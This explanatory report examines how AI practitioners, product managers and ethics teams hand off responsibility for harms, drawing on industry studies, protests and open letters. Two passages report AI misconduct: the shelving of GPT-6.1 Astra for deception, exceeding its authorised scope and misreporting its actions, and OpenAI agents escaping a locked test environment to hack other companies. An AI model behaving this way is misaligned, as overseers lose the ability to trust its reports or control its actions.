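Some harms depend on a choice that only the maker can make. Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that every machine-learning system begins with a goal someone chose, and that responsibility should depend on how specific each person's intentions were and how foreseeable the result was. Hilbert cites an algorithm meant to identify patients who needed extra care. Its designers had it predict health-care costs instead of health needs, and it gave Black patients less access to care than equally sick white patients. The designers could have questioned that choice without knowing which hospitals would buy the product.

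Hilbert's argument is less helpful for a language model whose initial goal was to predict the next word. Somebody chose that goal, but we can infer very little from the choice about whether a customer will use the model to write bedtime stories or fake medical advice. The case for holding the maker responsible therefore has to rest mostly on which misuses were foreseeable, and that doesn't settle what the maker should do about them. A foreseeable misuse may justify a filter, a warning or a refusal to provide support, but not withdrawing the model. Engineers can't be expected to list every possible use, but they should still be able to answer a question about the most common abuse.

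### What general-purpose models have changed

When Widder and Nafus did their interviews, a typical component was a framework or a specialised model. Many developers now start from a general-purpose model instead. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who publish generative AI models about how they document those models. Most of the models were fine-tuned versions of other people's. Several interviewees were unsure who should report bias or test the model for a particular use. One acknowledged that his model might treat men and women differently but thought he didn't need to report it, because the training data was public and someone else might already be checking.

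One of Tang and colleagues' participants could specify the proper use of an older model that detected empathy in text, but not that of a large language model. Another tested models more extensively when he built them for particular customers, and told users of his openly published models to check the quality themselves. His case is some of the best evidence for the mechanism, because the same person behaved differently when he knew who would use the model. But those customers were also paying, and he tested what they cared about. If the customer is a hospital, that may not include everything that matters to its patients.

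AI supply chains have become very large. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents to find relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They describe a structure in which control is concentrated among a few suppliers at the top, while use and risk spread rapidly at the bottom. Their search started from 36 large model providers and missed private deals, so it can't establish exactly how concentrated the industry is.

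Companies at the bottom of the supply chain often can't get the information they need. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep information confidential, suppliers may not know they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when components interact. Nobody reliably steps in after harm occurs, either. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of reported AI failures, found no responses to the harm in cases where a business or individual had deployed a large company's language model, even though it was clear who could have taken responsibility for it. One such case was an AI-written sitcom that the streaming site Twitch suspended over a transphobic and homophobic segment.

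General-purpose models have probably made it easier for ordinary engineers to treat ethics as someone else's responsibility. Those who make the models know less about how they will eventually be used, and those who build on the models know less about what went into them. This excuse has become weaker for the few companies that make the largest models, because they have the means to study misuse and a single change to their model can affect thousands of products. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose median rating was that developers of general-purpose models are "highly" or "primarily" responsible for addressing nearly all of 24 risks. These are opinions about who should act, and they don't show that the developers agree.

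According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act gives duties to companies along the whole AI supply chain, and treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. The revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to manufacturers of defective components and software, so a supplier can be liable even if it was careful. But the liability falls on the company, and the engineer who built the component may never hear about the problem if the company gives it to someone else.

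## Product managers and ethics teams who are expected to take over

An engineer can pass an ethical question to the product manager, who sets the team's priorities, or to the ethics team, if there is one. Some of the practitioners in the earlier cases expected a product team to handle these questions. Whether that is reasonable depends on what those colleagues do with them. When researchers interviewed product managers and ethics staff, many thought the decision belonged to somebody else.

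### Product managers who trust that someone has checked

In earlier studies, engineers, designers and company ethicists described product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product is released and whether anyone spends time on its ethical problems. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers for their own view. The study included only product managers who used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in their work or were building it into products.

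The study included interviews with 25 product managers in the United States, most of them in the technology industry, followed by a survey of 303 people who gave "product management" as their field on a recruitment site. Only 49 per cent of the survey respondents described their role as product manager, and another 24 per cent worked in product marketing. Google funded the research. Some interviewees were recommended by other interviewees, so the group may have been unusually interested in responsible AI.

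Even so, some of them had done little about it because they believed other teams were handling it. Most of these people worked at larger companies with more specialised departments. One, whom the researchers call Peter, described the many teams and the bureaucracy a product passes through before launch and said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". A company with that much bureaucracy may well have had somebody check, but Peter was guessing, and he didn't mention who had checked or what they had looked for.

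Smith and colleagues don't say how many interviewees thought like Peter. They suggest that product managers are especially prone to this assumption because they deal with so many teams, but they interviewed nobody in other jobs for comparison. The survey doesn't show how common the assumption is either. About 77 per cent of respondents said that they or their teams lacked clarity about what responsible use looks like, and only 17 per cent ticked a lack of clarity about expectations or about its relevance to their role. But a manager who felt sure that the job belonged to another department would have had no reason to tick that second box. The percentages are also a little rough, since 27 per cent chose "none" and at least a few of them must also have ticked a challenge.

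Product managers also had a career reason to avoid ethical questions. One interviewee explained that promotions depend on shipping products, so stopping people from shipping without telling them how to proceed would be a disaster for the company. This may be why the easiest precautions were the most common. Around 80 per cent of respondents had taken at least one precaution. Forty-seven per cent had considered data privacy and acted to protect it, which can mean as little as reading a supplier's terms of service. Thirty per cent had tested for bias, 25 per cent had audited a generative AI tool, and 14 per cent had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

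Smith and colleagues then compared these actions with what respondents reported about their workplaces. People whose leaders were committed to responsible AI, or whose companies had principles or policies on it, were more likely to have taken each of the eight precautions in the survey. The largest figure was for adversarial testing, reported in the paper's abstract as "up to fourteen times more likely". That overstates the result, because the figure, 14.44, is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5 per cent of people at companies without a policy did adversarial testing, multiplying their odds by 14.44 would bring the share to about 43 per cent, which is less than nine times as many. The survey also can't establish that policies caused the testing. A company that worries about safety will probably both write a policy and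 pay for tests, and the same respondent reported both.

The interviewees generally saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold their leaders' standards, and thought more senior managers made the important ethical decisions. Smith and colleagues ask where the chain ends if engineers think product managers decide and product managers think their own managers do. They also warn against using these findings to excuse product managers. Someone who can't order an audit can still ask what data a model was trained on, and 38 per cent of the respondents had asked about the data or the model.

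### From "ethics owners" to responsible AI departments

Corporate ethics programmes are much older than today's AI products. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* cites a 1999 study of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies. Most had adopted ethics codes and policies, which cost little, but they differed widely in how fully they implemented them. The study concluded that such programmes depend heavily on a company's other systems and informal habits.

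In 2019 Metcalf, Moss and boyd called people in technology companies whose job was to deal with ethical problems "ethics owners". The name may lead colleagues to conclude that ethics isn't their responsibility. These jobs were often defensive. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, cite the 2019 work as evidence that companies sometimes told staff to respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities instead of looking for harmful bias.

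Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. They found that awareness of responsible AI has grown. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and a few believed their work raised no such issues. Participants in later studies could more often explain why these things matter. Most of the comparisons over time are between different groups of people, who may have differed to begin with. Vaast, however, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

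But this trend is weak evidence that practitioners accept responsibility. Deng and colleagues count people as aware if they recognise that responsible AI exists and matters to their organisation, whether or not they have to do anything about it. Every engineer in a company could be aware in this sense and still expect the ethics team to do the work.

The work has also become more professional. In the early studies, developers discovered bias by chance or began checking for it after a casual chat at work. Since 2023, many practitioners have described regular testing procedures, and companies have created jobs for responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some employers now count good model documentation towards employees' performance targets.

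More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that even practitioners with responsible AI duties often lacked the necessary expertise. More than 120 also reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams were short of staff, and people burned out doing work beyond their formal roles. Start-ups had even more trouble finding time for responsible AI work. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and only two of the papers used controlled experiments, so we know much more about what practitioners say they do than about whether their work makes products less harmful.

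Ethics teams can also disappear. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight American technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. They included former staff because layoffs and turmoil had repeatedly hit such teams. Several participants lost their jobs before the study began or after their interviews. When a senior ethics employee at one company lost their job, a colleague informally took on some of the work with volunteers. Another participant said the teams' work "really can be wiped out overnight". Ethics teams are vulnerable when money is short because they have no product of their own to sell. After an ethics team has gone, engineers elsewhere in the company may still assume that somebody is checking for bias.

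The latest studies in Deng and colleagues' review describe more jobs dedicated to responsible AI, but still far fewer staff working on it than on ordinary model development. At the companies that build the most powerful models, new laws have since given some of this work a legal basis. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, maps the company's safety practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. An engineer at OpenAI in 2026 therefore has more reason than one at a small start-up to believe that somebody else is testing for serious risks.

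### What ethics teams can measure and what they can change

Ahlawat and colleagues conducted their interviews between February and July 2023. Five of the eight companies had at least 80,000 employees. One participant said that every team in the company used AI, but that the ethics team had no product of its own and had to find products to work on. Ethics staff often worked with whoever was willing, typically people who were already interested in fairness and had time to spare. The products they examined were therefore not necessarily the ones most likely to hurt someone.

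Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring seldom disrupts a product team's work, but a fix may delay a launch or remove a feature. One team managed to add a fairness measure to its company's system for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by showing them to different users. Engineers would then see the fairness result next to the business results. A participant said that getting people to act on the measure was a separate problem.

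An applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before the shipping date learned that it "doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures. In another case, the scientist's team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team considered that feature a selling point and kept it, but accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice about other parts of the system.

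Compulsory reviews gave ethics teams more influence. At one company, ethics staff began by "banging on virtual doors" to persuade product teams to take part in a voluntary review. The company's leaders later made the review a condition of release. Where reviews were compulsory, reviewers could insist on essential changes before a launch and schedule others for later versions.

Otherwise, ethics staff had to present their concerns as something the company already cared about. Presenting them as legal issues worked best. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Presenting them as ways to improve the product for users also worked. In a crisis, such as a scandal or a tense election, companies sometimes let the ethics team change a model quickly. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum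 viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version a company will release.

Many concerns fit none of these descriptions. A manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a project going if it carried no near-term legal risk and would make the product noticeably worse. An engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team resisted because the change was too small to affect its main targets. When one team moved from explaining AI decisions to legal compliance, a member felt it was now doing right by the company and not by the people who would use its products.

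Not everyone on these teams wanted more power. Many thought their job was to supply good information and that they lacked the background to decide on trade-offs. The scientist with the three-month deadline was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to save time, but still thought product managers should make the final decision, because a model also has to be useful and affordable.

Peter trusted that his colleagues had approved the product, and this scientist left the decision to people like Peter. The two studies don't show that any one company employs both kinds of people. If one does, its product manager and ethics team could pass an engineer's question back and forth without anyone deciding it.

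### The case for leaving ethics to specialists

None of this shows that engineers are wrong to hand over ethical questions. A surgeon leaves the anaesthetic to an anaesthetist, and patients are safer for it. An argument for doing the same with ethics might run like this:

1. Dealing well with ethical questions takes skill that most engineers don't have.
2. Ethics specialists or product managers have that skill.
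3. They also have the information and authority to act on it.
4. So an engineer who hands an ethical question to them has done her duty.

There is much evidence that the work takes skill. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to make a model fair by deleting data on people's sex. This often fails because other data can indicate it. In the CV-screening model from the beginning of this report, a gap in work history might suggest that an applicant is a woman who took time off to have children. Other practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. An engineer who does this may do more harm than one who admits she needs help, because her colleagues will think the problem is solved.

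Noticing a problem is often much easier. In How We Get to Next's *What Our Tech Ethics Crisis Says About the State of Computer Science*, technology ethics researcher Casey Fiesler describes a journalist asking a researcher about the possible downsides of the video-fabrication technology she worked on. In Fiesler's paraphrase, the researcher replied that her job was to build the technology and that considering the implications was other people's job. When Fiesler showed her students a fake video of Barack Obama and asked how people might use the technology, the resounding answer was "Fake news". The students were taking an ethics class and had been prompted to think of uses, but their answer didn't require any special training.

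It is less clear that the specialists have the skill. Many product managers and compliance staff in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed felt unprepared to turn a company's principles into something engineers could build, and engineers struggled to explain the results of fairness tests to them. Generative AI has widened this gap because it can produce so many outputs that even deciding what would count as a fair one is difficult. One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees said that many people didn't know what to test or why. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) recommends that practitioners develop both ethical and technical competence. It draws on only seven interviews and 51 survey responses, about half from people who worked in software development rather than AI.

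Specialists only have to be better than the engineer at measuring bias, and someone who does it every week probably is. That is a good reason to let them choose the bias test and interpret the result.

The claim about information is weaker, because the engineer often has information that the specialists need. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants had tried to find out what models their own companies used. They found incomplete records, and sometimes models that nobody fully understood because the original developers had left. In one case, product teams did not give the ethics staff access to a version that matched what customers used, so the staff could audit the product effectively only by writing programs to collect data from it. If an engineer hands a question to such a team without explaining how she built the model, the team has to rediscover what she already knows.

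Product managers often have considerable authority but feel bound by shipping targets and their superiors, while ethics teams usually have little authority. But at least one company has recently cancelled the release of a major product after its own safety tests.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model in tests of whether it stayed within its authorised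 scope and how it reported its actions.

Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at carrying out tasks without human help. The faults are more serious in a model with that ability, because a person who isn't watching it has to rely on the model's report of what it did.

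The case for specialists is strongest here. An engineer who works on one part of a model could easily miss this kind of deception, because a model that misreports its actions may look successful to anyone who reads only its reports. Finding the problem takes carefully designed tests and a comparison with earlier models, and somebody must then be able to stop the launch. An engineer at OpenAI who left deception to the safety staff would have left it to people who tested for it and whose results affected what the company did. She would probably have added little by running a few tests of her own.

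It is less certain that the specialists had the authority themselves. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for powerful models, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to acknowledge any change publicly. The procedure may have changed by September 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August that OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

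If the leaders still had the last word, the safety staff had influence rather than authority. That makes no difference as long as the leaders agree with the staff, but it would matter a great deal if a competitor were about to release a similar model and the leaders were impatient.

Deception is also easier to raise than many other problems. Customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so the safety concern was also a concern about product quality. Ahlawat and colleagues' participants had the most trouble with harms that affected small groups of people and were neither illegal nor bad for business. The Astra decision is good evidence that a safety department can affect a company's most important product, but much weaker evidence that an ethics team could delay a profitable hiring tool because it was unfair to people who had taken a career break.

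### Live wires on a building site

Fiesler argues that even when a company has a skilled ethics team with real authority, the engineer still has duties of her own. A building site has safety engineers who audit its procedures, but safety is also everyone's job. An electrician can't leave live wires lying around and then say the safety engineer should have noticed and fixed them.

The comparison works well for hazards that the engineer creates and can recognise. The CV engineer chose to train her model on an employer's past decisions, and she is one of the few people who know exactly what is in that data. If she sees that the employer rejected almost everyone with a career gap and says nothing, she is at fault in the same way as someone who leaves a wire exposed.

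The building-site approach to safety works less well for harms that nobody can see without measuring them. An electrician knows which wires are live, but an engineer may not know that her hiring model rejects one group twice as often as another until somebody tests it. Workers on a building site also have a selfish reason to be careful, since they could step on the wire themselves, whereas the engineer will probably never apply for a job through her own model. If anything, software needs safety specialists more than building sites do, and their presence is more likely to make everyone else careless. When people take less care because they expect somebody else to deal with the consequences, economists call it moral hazard. Smith and colleagues think it helps explain why product managers neglected ethical questions.

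Fiesler adds that anyone who thinks ethics is someone else's job must at least make sure that someone else is doing it, and engage with them. Peter skipped this step. Specialists still save an engineer work if she has to check on them, because she only needs to find out whether anyone ran the fairness test, rather than repeat it. That may take one email, and a company can make it easier still. One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees described a tool that tracked every request to use data for a product, including the data's licence and how people had collected it. Once somebody approved the request, a reference number went into the product's record, where the security, compliance or accounting departments could find it. With a similar record for fairness tests, Peter could have looked up what his colleagues had approved.

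So the CV engineer can reasonably let an ethics team choose the fairness measure, run the test and advise on whether the result is acceptable. She should tell the team where her training data came from and what worries her about it, make sure a specific person has taken on the question, and fix any problems the team finds in her part of the system. If the company has closed the team, or the product manager has ignored its findings, she can no longer say somebody else is dealing with the problem. She may not be able to solve it alone, and some engineers in that position have protested or resigned.

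## Engineers who have ethical concerns but little power to act

An engineer who resigns in protest sees ethics as her responsibility. Other engineers may share her concerns but say nothing, because they expect to lose the argument or can't afford to lose their job. An interviewer could easily mistake their silence for indifference. Ruster lists "power to act" as one of four common barriers to responsible AI work, alongside modularity, organisational culture and the belief that technology is neutral.

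### What 115 software engineers worried about

For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. Without defining ethics, they asked whether respondents had ever had an ethical concern about a system they were supposed to work on, what they did about it and how it ended. The survey wasn't limited to AI, though most interviewees were building "smart" systems of some kind. Half the respondents had been coding for at least 15 years.

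Seventeen people wrote about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. Several had worked on navigation for autonomous drones. One described software that stored what people typed into a sign-up form before they submitted it, and another described a system that monitored how well grocery stockers stayed on task. Only three wrote about making inequality worse, so a fairness checklist would have missed most of these engineers' concerns.

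The study can't show how many engineers have such concerns, because the researchers recruited people who had them, partly through channels about software ethics. An engineer who considered ethics another team's job would have had little reason to fill in the form. The respondents also described their own conduct, and may remember trying harder than they did. But the study is useful for seeing what happens to engineers who try to act on their concerns.

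### What happened when they objected

Widder and colleagues sort the concerns by how much of the employer's business they called into question.

| What the engineer objected to | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding a property's coordinates, which could wrongly deny its owner insurance | The client rejected a fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
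| A product | A model to find people likely to take on unsustainable debt | The engineer left, and doubted that the firm could finish the work alone |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

The same man reported the crane error and objected to the insurance feature. He had lost belongings in a flood himself, and he suggested that the software answer "maybe" for properties near a boundary so that somebody could check them. The client told him she didn't care. His skill and conscience were presumably much the same in both cases, but the crane company, unlike the insurance client, wanted to hear about errors because there had been several high-profile crane accidents.

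Even managers who agreed with an objection did not always act on it. One engineer's boss wanted an app to track workers' locations at all times, even though most had installed it on their personal phones. The engineer proposed turning tracking off whenever workers left the site. His boss agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but said the fix was too much work.

Some engineers got their way by appealing to something their employer already cared about, as ethics teams often do. A machine-learning researcher worried that facial identification, which determines whose face is in a picture, would lead to surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too understaffed to build it, and the team moved to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. Others refused outright. An engineer on hospital software told a manager to write him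 up or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update.

A few respondents deliberately did bad work, including one who built a poor tool for getting past spam filters. Doing so may limit the damage, but it also hides the engineer's objection from anyone who might act on it. Another respondent let somebody else take a contract and later thought it would have been more ethical to take it himself and do a bad job.

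Resigning sometimes stopped a project. One contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left. But an employer can often find a replacement. The chief executive of the data company Palantir, cited by Widder and colleagues, said that some of his favourite employees had left over its work for US immigration authorities, but the contract continued.

The study does not count how many concerns ended well, so we can't say how often objecting works. It concludes that ethics training should help engineers build the power to solve problems as well as spot them. That seems right for people like its respondents, who had already spotted a problem, but some engineers may still need help noticing one.

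### Money, visas and seniority

In May 2022 Widder advertised the survey at the end of a post on the blog of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In the post, *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (Widder, 2022), Widder told engineers with unmet concerns that they could find work elsewhere with little or no gap in employment or loss of pay. Some survey respondents could do this. Others had families to support, and one gave only "Money" as the reason it was hard to act.

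Engineers' power to act on their concerns depended a good deal on luck outside work. One interviewee could go without pay because he had life insurance money from his father's death. Another's parents had promised that he wouldn't become homeless. An interviewee also pointed out that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas, which depend on having a job, often have to find a new job very quickly or leave the country if they lose or leave their current one. They may then take whatever is available.

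Seniority helped people get reassigned, particularly at companies with many other projects, but it did not protect everyone. A director told one interviewee in humanitarian aid that he couldn't fire someone under contract, but that their career in the sector was "pretty much over". Another interviewee suggested rising into leadership and changing things from there, but thought you would have to compromise your ideals heavily on the way up.

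Both hostile and friendly bosses made it harder to object. One man found it easier when he worked remotely, because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

### How "I can't change this" becomes "this is not my job"

After his client and his manager both dismissed his concerns, the engineer with the insurance feature became anxious and depressed, and then cynical. In later jobs he tried not to get too involved, so that he could leave more easily if somebody asked him to do something unethical. Another interviewee said that when you have dependants, you can "talk yourself into" believing you have no real choice.

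Engineers who have little power to act on their concerns could easily stop asking what the software is for, and may well describe this as a sensible division of labour. This is a conjecture, because Widder and colleagues didn't follow anyone through that change. It would fit Bandura's theory, since leaving the question to another department spares a person the discomfort of knowing about a harm and failing to stop it. The change may begin before some people's first job. Abdalla and colleagues report that some students justified their job applications by saying they couldn't avoid unethical workplaces.

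An engineer who lacks power and one who denies having a duty may say the same thing. A record of an overruled objection would help an observer tell them apart, but seeing how they act when objecting becomes less risky would help more. One respondent's company had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use. If an engineer who had never complained opted out as soon as her company adopted such a policy, fear of the consequences had probably stopped her before. If she could opt out without penalty and stayed on the project, she may have had no objection, or may have thought the decision was somebody else's.

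An engineer who says she is powerless has a weaker excuse if she never uses the discretion she does have. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) observes that developers usually have the greatest influence over how a task becomes software. In its example, a team has to find a way to keep birds off a property. The team may have no say in whether the owner should get rid of the birds, but it can compare the ways of doing so and weigh the ethical considerations.

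An engineer who sincerely believes she has no power to act may be partly mistaken about her own job. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene for ethical reasons but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they made.

Regret is another sign that developers aren't indifferent to ethics, because people seldom regret things they consider none of their business. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. Over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, but most also said they would turn a blind eye in a compromising position at work. They could be afraid of losing their jobs, or they could care somewhat but prefer a quiet life. Regret alone doesn't show which.

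### Google employees and Project Maven

Engineers usually have more leverage when they protest together, because several thousand are harder to replace than one. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. They told chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

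Most of the signatories can't have worked on Maven, since so many signed. They were taking responsibility for what their company did beyond their own tasks. They were a small minority of Google's staff, though we don't know how many of the others disagreed and how many were afraid to sign.

The protest had more effect on Google than on the Pentagon. Palantir and other companies continued the work, and the military has since expanded the programme. In 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed from its principles the pledge about weapons and surveillance, a concession that employees had won but could not make permanent.

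The mathematician Norbert Wiener could refuse more easily than a Google engineer can, because he decided whether to publish his own papers. In a 1947 letter that Ruster quotes, he said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". If a Google engineer refuses to write some code, a manager can ask a colleague to write it instead.

Maven wasn't an isolated case. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes 150 documented collective actions and examines several successful campaigns. Most of Widder and colleagues' interviewees worked outside the big technology companies, where such actions may be much less familiar. One of them had tried some union organising, but was doing it alone.

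Employees have continued to protest, with mixed results. In 2025 Microsoft fired several people who had protested against its work for the Israeli military. That September it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit used them to store Palestinians' phone calls. It is hard to know how much the protests contributed to that decision.

In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time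 to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Like the Maven protesters, the signatories were asking their employers to give up business.

### The 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier"

A larger group of AI company employees signed a letter in July 2026, this time to the US government. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

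The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then exceed people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work. It does not yet ask any company to slow down, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

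On the day the letter came out, it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, perhaps because they thought signing could hurt them, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. By 2 August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an early estimate that the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

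One can read the letter as an act of responsibility, because Swante Scholz of Google and Nicholas Joseph of Anthropic both wrote about harm that their own employers might help cause. Scholz wrote that he worried Google was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, described how AI had sped up his team's work and said that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous.

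They asked the government for help because of a problem known as the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI companies would both prefer that everyone slow down. A company that slows down alone loses ground, and the dangerous technology arrives anyway. If the other company slows down first, its rival can gain by going ahead. Each company therefore keeps going whatever the other does, and both get a result they didn't want. A government could change this by holding both to the same rules.

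A less flattering reading is that the signatories asked Washington to solve their own problem. They promised nothing about their own work. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky as saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

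Mowshowitz's follow-up, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Irving thinks the danger is now so great that it is irrational for anyone to continue, and that each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz wasn't yet convinced. The follow-up also prints a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of their promises to halt development under certain conditions. Axios reports that, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI had to pause its model training because of the hacking incident. A company can evidently stop some work by itself, at least for a while, but staying stopped is much harder while competitors carry on.

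Which reading is fairer depends on who signed. A data engineer at Meta can't slow the company down. According to The Next Web, on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Signing in public was one of the few useful things the data engineer could do, and a government is the right body to ask for rules that bind every competitor.

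A chief executive has more options. Amodei can't make OpenAI slow down, but he can move Anthropic's staff from making models more capable to making them safer. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, thinks all the labs invest so little in safety that such a move would be in their own interest. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter but added that he wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The Next Web reports that Amodei has suggested a government agency that could test the most advanced models and halt a dangerous release. The agency would restrict Anthropic too, but only once the government had set it up.

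The letter is also about one danger, runaway AI research. Someone can fear that and still expect the product team to check a hiring model for bias. Of the 70 public comments akrolsmir copied, only one, by a project manager at Meta, mentions discrimination.

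## The NeurIPS conference's demand that researchers discuss harms

In 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, required everyone who submitted a paper to write about its possible effects on society. It received more than 9,000 submissions that year. The requirement resembled an experiment that outside researchers can rarely run inside a company, because it made answering an ethical question part of people's work without changing most of their working conditions.

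### The proposal to change peer review

NeurIPS referred its authors to a proposal by twelve computing researchers. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox et al., 2021), first published as a blog post in 2018, criticized their field for advertising the benefits of its inventions and hardly ever mentioning the harms. It compared this to medical researchers writing about what a treatment cures but not its side effects.

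As a remedy, Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers, the fellow researchers who assess papers and grant proposals, require authors to discuss "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors would have to support their claims with earlier research or reputable journalism. As a first test of "reasonable", Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had already received a lot of press coverage. They would still publish a paper that seemed likely to do more harm than good, but they thought a researcher who kept choosing such projects should find it harder to get a job or a promotion.

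They expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology, and answered that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits. This is a good answer to someone who predicts that a method will help doctors but calls its other uses unknowable. It is weaker against someone who promises no benefits. They also expected some authors to paste in stock paragraphs, and thought even this would be better than silence. That is less convincing, since an author who has pasted in a paragraph may feel that she has dealt with the matter.

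### What authors had to write in 2020

The NeurIPS (2020) call for papers required authors to provide "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", including its ethical aspects. They were to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit.

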